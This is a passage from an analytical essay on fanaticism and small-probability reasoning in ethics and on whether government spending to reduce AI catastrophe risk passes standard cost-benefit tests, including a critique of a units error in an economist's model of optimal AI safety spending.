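Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. The main objection to it is that it seems absurd, but he doubts that such intuitions are reliable when probabilities are small. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies give good reason to distrust intuitions about small risks in general, but they don't show that the victim in Pascal's mugging should hand over his wallet.

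Wilkinson also uses a version of the devil's argument, and admits that an opponent could refuse one of the trades. His other arguments are about what refusing commits people to. One consequence is that tiny changes in probability can matter enormously. In a summary of the paper, Thornley points out that people would sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities to know which option was best. They could avoid this only by accepting that multiplying all the stakes by the same factor can change which gamble is better, which Wilkinson also finds hard to accept.

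Another argument adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection about Egyptology. If total value has an upper limit, how much a new life adds depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt. A donor might then need historical evidence to choose between malaria nets and AI safety.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, thinks it can be reasonable to care about things we can't affect. Suppose a black hole is about to destroy the Earth, and there is time to build only one of two spacecraft designs to carry a few survivors away. The first works only if the universe is huge and full of other civilizations, and the second only if it is small and otherwise empty. The two theories are equally likely. Tarsney would build the second, because then intelligent life will almost certainly continue somewhere whichever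 theory is true. So what people on Earth should do depends partly on whether distant civilizations exist, which nobody on Earth can affect.

Fanaticism has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas describe a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize grows with each toss. They choose the prizes so that a fanatic would prefer a one-in-four chance of the second prize to the first prize for certain, a one-in-eight chance of the third to the second for certain, and so on. The fanatic then prefers the game to every prize it could yield. After winning any prize, a fanatic would pay to exchange it for another play.

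Given very weak further assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. This is a problem for anyone who uses fanaticism to support work on AI, because if humanity's future is finite, fanatics must rank protecting it below research on exotic matter that might produce infinitely many lives. They could put AI safety first only if it offered a better chance of an infinite good, which is not the reason most of its supporters give.

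### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton takes the opposite approach in *How to Avoid Maximising Expected Utility* (2019). He revives the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1714 suggestion that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton's argument, as Wilkinson reports it, is that you only live once. Maximizing expected value is a good policy for someone who faces the same gamble many times, because the gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-trillion chances to average out.

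Wilkinson grants that this is persuasive when people are choosing for themselves. He finds it less compelling in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. That seems right for thousands of independent medical projects, but it is less reassuring about extinction, because humanity has only one future and so can't average over many.

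Discounting also needs a threshold below which chances are ignored. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon put it at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Any threshold produces odd results near it. If it is one in 100,000, a slightly better chance than that counts in full, so a large enough prize at those odds still beats any certain good. At slightly worse odds, no prize counts at all. A chance of creating one good life would be better than a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ if the first were just above the threshold and the second just below it.

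Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, argues that nobody can be perfectly precise about probabilities, so any rule about ignoring outcomes with zero probability must allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the rule with this margin would then need a further margin, and so on until people could ignore every outcome.

Another problem with discounting small probabilities is how to divide up the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be treated as one likely outcome or as billions of slightly different ones, each of which may be too improbable to count. If it is divided the second way, discounting makes the ten years worthless, and it would do the same to human survival, which could also happen in countless ways.

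Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. It sorts the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme at each end, up to some total probability, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into many similar ones then makes no difference. They still think the results near the threshold are implausible.

Even the repaired version is open to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in a million and owns a ticket in a two-stage lottery. One ticket in 1,000 gets through the first stage, and one in 10,000 of those then saves a billion lives. The overall chance is one in ten million, so the owner ignores it and pays a penny to swap the ticket for one that saves a single life if it gets through the first stage. If it gets through, the original ticket would now have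 a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion lives, so the owner pays another penny to swap back. The owner ends up one penny poorer than if they had kept the original ticket if it fails the first stage, and two pennies poorer if it gets through.

An owner who thinks ahead can avoid the loss, but only by refusing a swap that discounting recommends. Petra Kosonen has developed money-pump arguments against discounting in detail. Fanatics can be exploited too, as the coin game shows, though that game needs infinitely many possible prizes.

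### Small chances and small changes

Discounting small probabilities may also fail to block the conclusions that worry people most. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes small probabilities from small changes in probability. When someone gives money to reduce existential risk, extinction and survival both already have substantial probabilities. The gift makes survival slightly more likely, rather than creating a tiny chance of survival where extinction was otherwise certain.

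If a gift raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.00001%, neither survival nor extinction is in the tails, so tail discounting gives the gift full weight. But tail discounting can exclude the possibility of a vast future. A 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years would still count with a threshold of 0.01%, but not with a threshold of 1%.

To rule out such gifts, an anti-fanatic needs a stronger principle, that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability, however far apart the outcomes are. Tarsney proves that this principle makes preferences circular. Suppose a wheel has 1,000 equally likely sectors, each of which saves a million lives. Someone adds one life to every sector and takes 1,000 lives away from the first. If the anti-fanatic's threshold is one in 1,000, this counts as an improvement, because a sure gain outweighs a one-in-1,000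 chance of losing something larger. The same change is then made with the second sector, the third, and so on. After 1,000 rounds, every sector has gained and lost 1,000 lives, so the wheel is back where it started, even though the anti-fanatic counted every round as an improvement.

With a threshold of one in a trillion, the circle would take a trillion steps, so it is unlikely to harm anyone much in practice. Still, the proof assumes little more than that every outcome could be at least slightly better, and it suggests that no coherent theory can satisfy all of our intuitions against fanaticism.

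Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* favors a moderate theory over one that recommends actions that almost certainly won't work. Tarsney's 2026 book defends a position in between, on which rational people may be more or less fanatical but may not go to either extreme. I think this is the most attractive option so far, though it means that two reasonable people with the same evidence and moral views could disagree about whether to fund a long shot.

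### How long can a difference last?

Whether this matters for AI depends on how small the chances are. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is public health programs, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life by his count. The second is reducing existential risk, for example by funding research on dangerous pathogens. For the second, he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now.

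In his models, the influence of the grant fades because later events can cancel it. A civilization that the grant saved might destroy itself anyway. If humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere. Suppose such events happen at an average rate of r per year. The chance that the grant still makes a difference t years into the far future is then e^(−rt), and the value of the grant is

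p × (value in year t × e^(−rt), added up over all future years),

where p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years.

Tarsney deliberately makes p very small. He supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for 1,000 years, they would raise the chance of success by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total effort, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

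In one model, humanity stays on Earth for up to 500 million years and produces six billion years of healthy life annually. In the other, it also starts to settle other stars in 3022, moving outward at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, at least until the Milky Way is full. The table gives the grant's value as a multiple of the health programs' value.

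| Yearly rate of canceling events (r) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity stays on Earth, the grant is the better choice only if canceling events happen less often than about once in 80 million years. Tarsney thinks this is extremely demanding, since another intelligent species could plausibly evolve sooner than that. If humanity settles space, they need only be rarer than once in 7,400 years, which is plausible but far from obvious. Even then, the benefits needn't stretch into the very distant future, since at one event per 100,000 years, nearly all of the value comes within the next one or two million years.

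Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about which model and which rate are right. He gives the space model a 0.1% chance of being correct and, if it is, a 0.1% chance that the rate is one in a million or lower. This makes a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit 47 million times as large as the health programs', so the grant's expected value is 47 times theirs. If he instead gives a one-in-a-billion chance to a future in which humanity settles space and surrounds the stars with computers full of happy simulated people, the grant's expected value is more than 1,000 times theirs.

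These results depend on tiny probabilities. In the first case, the chance that the grant saves humanity and that a future of this kind follows is one in 50 trillion times one in a million, or one in 50 quintillion. Someone who ignored one-in-a-million futures would choose the health programs instead. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who are happy to maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it relies heavily on probabilities this small.

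The answer is very different if p is larger. Benjamin Todd estimated in 2017 that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. If returns are constant, $1 million then buys a one-in-ten-million chance of saving humanity, five million times Tarsney's figure. Each year that humanity survived on Earth would add 600 expected years of healthy life, so the grant would add more than the health programs if civilization lasted just 17 years beyond the 1,000 that Tarsney leaves out. Todd's and Tarsney's numbers are both little more than educated guesses, but the gap between them matters much more here than any dispute in decision theory.

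### When the case needs fanaticism

Fanaticism is sufficient for the astronomical-value case if the possible future is vast enough, at least when the alternative is an ordinary finite good. How vast it must be depends on the odds. With Tarsney's value of p, the grant has to secure about 17 quadrillion future lives in expectation to match the 333 that the health programs save. Bostrom's figure for a billion years on Earth is lower, at 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶).

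With better odds, the case doesn't need fanaticism. In the earlier example from Greaves and colleagues, the AI grants cut the risk by one in 100,000. To match global health charities, they needed only 40 billion future people, or 400 years at ten billion people a century. Someone who dislikes long shots can therefore ignore the small chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Suppose they think that if humanity avoids the catastrophe, it has an even chance of lasting another thousand years and otherwise dies out at once. The grants then save 500,000 lives in expectation, compared with 400,000 for the health charities.

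That is a much smaller advantage than 2,500 to one, and a modest doubt about any other premise could reverse it. So people who reject fanaticism can still think AI safety is the best use of a donation, but they can't claim that the size of the future makes it the best use almost regardless of the details.

They may also have to accept longer odds than they would like. Tarsney's 2026 book points out that we are hugely uncertain about how much good and bad the rest of the world contains, including all the lives already lived. Pick any total amount of value that the world might or might not reach. Saving one life makes the difference only if the world would otherwise have fallen short by less than a life. If our uncertainty spans ten billion lives, the chance of that is roughly one in ten billion. A long shot with a better chance than that of adding an enormous amount of value makes the world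 more likely to reach every such total. Any reasonable theory should then prefer it, fanatical or not. (This assumes that value simply adds up across everyone, and that extreme totals aren't too improbable.)

For the 333 lives that $1 million would save, the same reasoning puts the threshold at about one in 30 million. Todd's estimate meets this threshold if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the future will be vast. Tarsney's conservative figure is below it by a factor of more than a million. Tarsney considers choices of this kind borderline, and a wider range of uncertainty, for example about animal welfare, would lower the threshold. If the odds are worse than the threshold, the argument from the size of the future requires something close to fanaticism.

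## Does reducing AI risk pass the cost-benefit test governments already use?

Governments already use a cost-benefit test to decide whether a highway guardrail or a vaccine program is worth the money. The case for more public spending on AI safety, if based only on benefits to people alive today, depends on whether that spending passes the same test.

### How agencies put a price on safety

Agencies estimate what people will pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying, not what a person is worth. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one more of them would survive the year. Economists call that $14.2 million the value of a statistical life. It applies to many small reductions in risk, not to decisions about how much to spend on rescuing a particular child from a well.

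Researchers can find these prices by asking people or watching what they do. Someone who buys a smoke alarm or a bike helmet shows something about how much they value safety, and so does a pilot who wants extra pay to fly an untested plane. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies rely mainly on wages for risky jobs, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys.

The $14.2 million is the current US figure for analyses with a 2025 base year. It comes from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026. The value was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.8 million for 2021. The department raises it as prices and real incomes rise.

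Analysts also discount benefits that arrive later. At 7% a year, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved now (1/1.07¹⁰ = 0.51). At 2%, it counts for about 82% as much. The usual reasons are that the money could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer to have good things sooner.

The official US discount rates have changed twice since 2023. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets them in Circular A-94 for spending programs and Circular A-4 for regulations. The Biden administration replaced both circulars in November 2023. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the new A-4 lowered the default rate from 3% to 2%. The Trump administration's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) then told OMB to bring back the 2003 A-4, and OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final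 Circular A-4*. That April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) brought back the 1992 A-94.

A program of AI safety grants would fall under OMB's Circular A-94, *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992). Its base discount rate for public investments is 7% above inflation, roughly what private investment earned before tax at the time. OMB (2026) also publishes much lower rates, from 1.1% for three-year projects to 2.0% for thirty-year ones, but these are for leases and for cost-effectiveness studies, which look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal. Analysts often use such studies for defense systems because they can't put a dollar value on the benefits. If officials classed AI safety as defense, they might use a ten-year rate of 1.6%, but they would not be asking whether the goal was worth its cost.

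Under A-94, analysts also use expected values, focus on benefits to US citizens, and report effects on foreigners separately. In a supplementary check, they multiply public spending by 1.25 because taxes distort the economy and so cost more than they raise. OMB generally favors a program if its discounted benefits exceed its discounted costs.

The government does not apply the test everywhere. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. Reilly (2026) called this "a major departure from precedent" in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The change came in a rule on combustion turbines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Irfan reports that the agency will still consider those health effects, but without assigning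 them a dollar value. So the present-people case can appeal to a long-standing standard for public spending, though officials do not always follow it.

### From $400 billion to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the United States should spend $400 billion over ten years on a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. In their judgment, the package would lower the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate what that is worth, and choose cautious figures at nearly every step:

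1. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. If Americans face the same danger as everyone else, a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
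4. Suppose the government pays the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives ten years later. Discounting at 7% means dividing by 1.07¹⁰, or 1.967, which leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the American years of life that the package would save belong to people alive in 2025. Counting only their share leaves $517 billion.

Both totals are above $400 billion. The last step excludes even children born during the decade, and is slightly stricter than necessary. Those children have more years ahead of them than the average American, so they make up a smaller share of the lives than of the years. A method that values every life equally should count lives rather than years.

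Other choices also lower the total. If the benefit came after five years instead of ten, it would be worth $906 billion. The calculation leaves out foreigners and any disaster that kills fewer than five billion people. Shulman and Thornley note that British and American officials have recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones, because cancer is a worse way to die. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues.

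Even so, Shulman and Thornley are generous to the cautious version when they say the package passes "comfortably." Adding A-94's 25% for the burden of taxes raises the cost to $500 billion, just below the $517 billion benefit for living Americans. The package would fail if analysts valued years of life the way many health economists do. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, which would fall to about $330 billion if only people now alive were counted. They consider $100,000 too low because it is little more than a 1990s rule of thumb adjusted for inflation and growth. For comparison, $7 million spread over the average American's remaining 44 years is about $158,000 a year.

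Shulman and Thornley's less cautious assumptions give much larger benefits. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of what the package would achieve. They say benefits would then be over five times costs, though the $646 billion figure gives a ratio of about eight. If they also use $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio exceeds 20. The table adds two rows with the official figures now in force, $14.2 million per life and a 7% discount rate.

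| Cut in risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Value of the package | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.3 trillion | 3.3 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $14.2 million | 7% | $6.6 trillion | 16 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

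(The $14.2 million rows flatter the package slightly, since its costs will have risen with prices too.)

### How much does the AI money have to achieve?

AI accounts for very little of the $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley double the Biden administration's five-year request for pandemic preparedness to $176.4 billion. They add $122.4 billion for a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, $0.8 billion to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, up to $10 billion for nuclear risk, and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is $319.6 billion, of which biology makes up 94% and AI 3%. They round this total up to $400 billion.

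This matters because the biological measures could be valuable enough for the whole package to pass even if all the AI money were wasted. Shulman and Thornley argue that those measures are worth funding even if they only prevent pandemics like COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion. A-94 also requires analysts to look at the extra benefits that come from extra costs, so the AI spending should have to pass on its own.

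Shulman and Thornley don't publish a separate calculation for AI, but their assumptions are enough to make one. If a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a program that costs $10 billion breaks even when it cuts the risk by

0.1 × (10 ÷ 646) ≈ 0.0015 percentage points,

or about 1 in 65,000. The bill comes to about $30 for each American, spread over ten years. The next table shows how the break-even point moves when the assumptions change. The lower rows are harder to meet.

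| Assumptions | Cut in risk at which $10 billion breaks even |
|---|---|
| $14.2 million per life | 1 in 131,000 |
| The catastrophe kills everyone, not five in nine | 1 in 117,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious case | 1 in 65,000 |
| Cautious case, counting only Americans now alive | 1 in 52,000 |
| Only Americans now alive, and public spending multiplied by 1.25 | 1 in 41,000 |
| As in the row above, but at $100,000 per year of life | 1 in 26,000 |

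The figures in the table differ by at most a factor of five, so disagreements about how to value lives matter much less than how far $10 billion would lower the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is about 1%, as Ord's figure of 10% for the century implies, the program has to remove about 1/680 of the risk to pass the test. If the chance is 0.01%, it has to remove about 15%. If the chance is below 1 in 65,000, the program would fail even if it removed the risk completely.

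Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so spending $1 billion a year would be at least a tenfold increase. This low baseline strengthens the cost-benefit case, because the first extra dollars in a neglected field usually achieve more than later ones.

### Is the reduction more than a guess?

No one has measured the 0.1 percentage points, and there are no past catastrophes on this scale to estimate them from. To make the figure plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours, each consistent with what we know. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, and they call this a low bar. This thought experiment helps explain what the number means, but it isn't evidence that the number is right.

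They estimate the total risk at 1.85% for the decade, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about 5% of it. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is ambitious for a package made up mostly of pandemic measures. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at 0.06 points, so it fails if the true effect is half of the 0.1 points they claim.

A-94 calls for objective probabilities wherever possible. Where analysts have to use judgment, it requires them to explain the basis for their figures and test how the result changes with different ones. It also warns about subsidies for work that would have happened anyway. This is a problem for AI safety because the companies that build AI already do some safety research. If a federal grant pays for a study that a company would otherwise have funded, the risk stays the same. Some safety research may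 also make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, which could increase the risk.

Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates needn't be very accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. This reply is strong for AI alone, since if $10 billion lowered the risk by just 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000), it would still return more than $6 for each dollar spent.

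But a very low bar is easy to abuse. People have little feel for the difference between cutting risk by 1 in 65,000 and by 1 in 650,000, and almost any program meant to prevent a catastrophe could claim to achieve the smaller cut. It is better to build the estimate from parts that people can argue about. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this decade, that better research and governance could prevent a tenth of that risk, and that this program supplies a fiftieth of what is needed. The cut in risk is then 1% × 1/10 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000. That narrowly passes the 1 in 65,000 threshold, but halving any one of the three numbers would make it fail. If the program instead supplied a fifth of what is needed, the benefit would be ten times as large.

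### Can prices for everyday risks apply to everyone dying at once?

Another objection is that the value of a statistical life is estimated from people who face small, separate risks, and nobody knows what they would pay to avoid the end of the world. The objection combines worries about the size of the risk reduction and about everyone dying together.

The size of the risk reduction is not much of a problem for this calculation. The whole package lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, or 1 in 18,000 a year, and studies of willingness to pay often use a reduction of 1 in 10,000. At the break-even point for AI, each person's risk falls by only about 1 in 117,000 over the decade. The calculation therefore doesn't require anyone to pay $7 million to avoid certain death. Nobody could do that without having $7 million, so it would make no sense to multiply that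 sum by 330 million and call the result the price of American survival.

It is harder to account for everyone dying together. Roofers who accept extra pay for dangerous work expect that if they die, their children will live on. Most parents would presumably pay more to remove a risk that would also kill their children, which suggests that the standard figure is too low for extinction. But analysts can't simply add that extra amount, because the calculation already counts the children's lives.

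The method also makes the government indifferent between about 183,000 Americans dying in scattered accidents and a 1-in-1,000 chance that 183 million die together. The chance of mass death may seem much worse, because so few people would be left to rebuild, or better, because in all likelihood nobody would die. OMB acknowledges in A-94 that a risk's link to national income and similar conditions can matter more than how variable its outcome is, and it lets analysts adjust for this. A government that is especially averse to enormous losses would adjust the value upward. A downward adjustment would have to be large to make the spending fail the test. If the $10 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, the spending passes unless the value of a statistical life falls below about $1.1 million.

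AI programs also differ from ordinary safety policy in how likely they are to save anyone. A rule that makes every new car slightly safer will almost certainly save somebody, while an AI program at the break-even point has only a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Officials would have to defend spending $10 billion on something that will almost certainly change nothing. But from any one citizen's point of view, the two purchases look much the same, because each slightly lowers that person's risk of dying. People buy smoke alarms even though an alarm will almost certainly never save its owner's life, and the owner is no more or less safe if the neighbors would die in the same event. This comparison works well for someone who thinks public spending should serve each citizen's interests, and less well for someone who thinks a government should be able to point to results.

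### Does passing the test make AI a priority?

Even if AI spending passes the test, other programs may do far more good with the same money. An AI program that just breaks even costs $7 million per discounted life saved, so a government that could save lives for $1 million each should do that first. Shulman and Thornley say that their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transportation and environmental regulations. This is plausible, since the package costs about $4.3 million per discounted life on their cautious figures, but they don't rank it against other programs.

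Programs to reduce AI risk don't have to outrank other programs to support the claim that governments should spend more. A government can raise taxes or borrow, so it can fund every program whose benefits justify the cost of raising the money. A-94's factor of 1.25 is a rough attempt to include that cost. In practice, legislatures divide fixed sums, so a program with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.3 will often lose to one with a ratio of 10. A donor choosing among charities needs a ranking from the start, and isn't limited to saving Americans.

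The calculation is even less useful for judging whether to slow AI down. The $10 billion pays only for research and governance work. A policy of delay would need a separate calculation, because A-94 counts everything society gives up as a cost, not just what the government spends.

The answer also depends on who pays. If a country with 33 million people paid the whole $10 billion and counted only its own citizens, the spending would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 6,500 to be justified, because the country has a tenth as many lives to protect as the United States. Every country would then prefer that others paid. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments share the bill. In their example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but a coalition of countries could justify it.

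### The premises

For AI spending by itself, the argument needs four premises:

1. A government should fund a program if the expected benefits to its present citizens exceed the costs.
2. The prices people put on small everyday risks are a fair guide to the value of reducing the risk from AI.
3. A benefit ten years from now counts for at least half as much as the same benefit today.
4. Spending $10 billion of public money would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade by at least 1 in 65,000 (or about 1 in 52,000 if only living Americans count), compared with what would happen otherwise.

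No premise of the argument gives weight to people who don't exist yet. Including future generations would barely change the result anyway, because at a discount rate of 7% a year, a life saved in a century counts for less than one eight-hundredth of a life saved today. Shulman and Thornley also warn longtermists not to include future people indirectly, by counting billions of future lives to show that a program saves lives very cheaply and then comparing that low cost per life with a limit that governments set for saving people alive now.

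The argument doesn't need fanaticism either. The first premise does tell governments to go by expected value, but the largest possible benefit here is the survival of every living American. At $7 million per life, discounted over ten years, that is worth about $1,200 trillion. A $10 billion program fails if its chance of achieving this is less than about 1 in 117,000, however large the future might be.

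## How likely and how reducible must AI extinction be for the present-people case to hold?

A $10 billion program would be worth its cost even if it achieved very little. Some economists think the danger to people alive today would justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At that scale, the size of the risk and how far money can reduce it matter much more.

Suppose the United States spent 1% of its GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. The test that follows is back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, not a published result. GDP per person is about $85,000, so the program would cost each American $850 a year, or $8,500 in total. If a life is worth $10 million, a round figure that American agencies often use, the program breaks even when it lowers each person's risk of death by

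$8,500 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.00085,

which is 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. At the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million per life, the figure drops to 0.06 points. If the whole benefit came at the end of the decade and officials discounted it at 7% a year, a $10 million life would require about 0.12 points.

How demanding a 0.085-point reduction is depends on how much risk there is to remove. The table also shows a program about a third as large.

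| Each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe this decade | Share of that risk that 1% of GDP a year must remove | Share that $100 billion a year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% | 29% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 6% |
| 1% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

If the chance is below 0.085%, spending 1% of GDP would be a bad deal even if it made AI perfectly safe.

### A selfish person's safety budget

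The best-known argument for spending on this scale is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Jones (2025). He had earlier studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Here he assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much a purely selfish person would pay to make it safer.

In the model, a typical person has an income y for a period of about ten years and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the danger never returns. The person chooses x to maximize

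u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the enjoyment the person gets from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by improving the odds of survival as it would have done as consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means that

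s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

The elasticity η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of the person's remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million. Jones thinks η is plausibly at least 0.01. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so he suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

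To get more precise answers, he has to assume how risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The risk starts at δ₀, and spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The parameter α sets how quickly spending removes that fraction. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is a half, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Jones described this in slides from August 2025 as a cut from 1% to 0.75%, but the figure is not based on data.

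Jones finds that the person should spend 15.8% of income every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5% or a life is worth only $5 million, and 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied the effectiveness of spending, the initial risk (0% to 2%), the removable fraction (none to all), the value of life ($5 million to $15 million), and the period (five to 20 years). The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

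Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth in consumption. Jones gives a rule of thumb for this. Let ξ be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T the number of years in the period, and W the most that a person would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of income. Spending should be zero if

ξ × T × W < 1.

Jones puts W at 0.6 in the baseline, so the left side is ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if any one of the initial risk, the removable fraction or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value. A selfish person might therefore spend nothing because the risk is negligible. Even someone who takes the risk very seriously should spend nothing if nobody has any idea how to reduce it.

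### An error in the units

These results can't all be right. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. But by Jones's figures, eliminating all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of income, and the baseline spending eliminates two-thirds of it, which is worth about 0.4 years. That is about a quarter of the cost, so a selfish person wouldn't choose to spend this much.

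The mistake seems to be in the units. A footnote in the March 2025 version measures spending in units of a whole period's GDP, so one year's GDP is a tenth of a unit when the period lasts ten years. But the formula measures the value of life in single years of consumption. That value is 180 years, or about 120 after Jones allows for discounting and for the person being ten years older when the danger comes. In decades, it should be about 12, so the model overvalues life tenfold compared with the money spent to protect it. Jones's formula reproduces the published 15.8% only if the value of life stays in single years.

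With both quantities in decades, the rule of thumb gives 0.3 instead of 3, and the best baseline spending is zero. Solving the formula again for other levels of risk gives these results:

| Extinction risk without safety spending | Best share of GDP as published | Best share with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 3% | not reported | 2.7% |
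| 5% | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | not reported | 15.8% |

The risk has to be ten times as large to justify the published shares, and above about 2.4% to justify any spending. Jones reports 12 individual cases. With matching units, the best share falls to zero in all 11 cases that count only the person's own life, although the case with the most effective spending comes close to justifying some. The remaining case also gives weight to a future generation as large as the present one, and its best share falls from 29.5% to about 5%. A rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that spending would be zero in more than four-fifths of them. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, some spending would still be justified in about half.

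Jones's August slides have the same inputs and results as the March paper, and the abstract of the published chapter makes the same main claims. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones still gave an average of just over 8% of GDP, with zero in about a third of cases. Neither of the two economists who discussed the paper at conferences raised the mismatch, though Lashkari came close in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. One of his slides shows that the simple formula implies spending about $1,000 a person, while the baseline result is nearly $14,000, but it doesn't explain the gap.

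Jones is right that if a life is worth $10 million, a selfish person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to eliminate a 1% risk of death. Spread over ten years, that is about 12% of GDP a year. But this is the most it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk entirely, and how much to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years lowers a 1% risk by only 0.034 percentage points, well short of the 0.085 points needed to justify the cost. If the initial risk is 5%, the same spending lowers it by 0.17 points and is worth about twice its cost.

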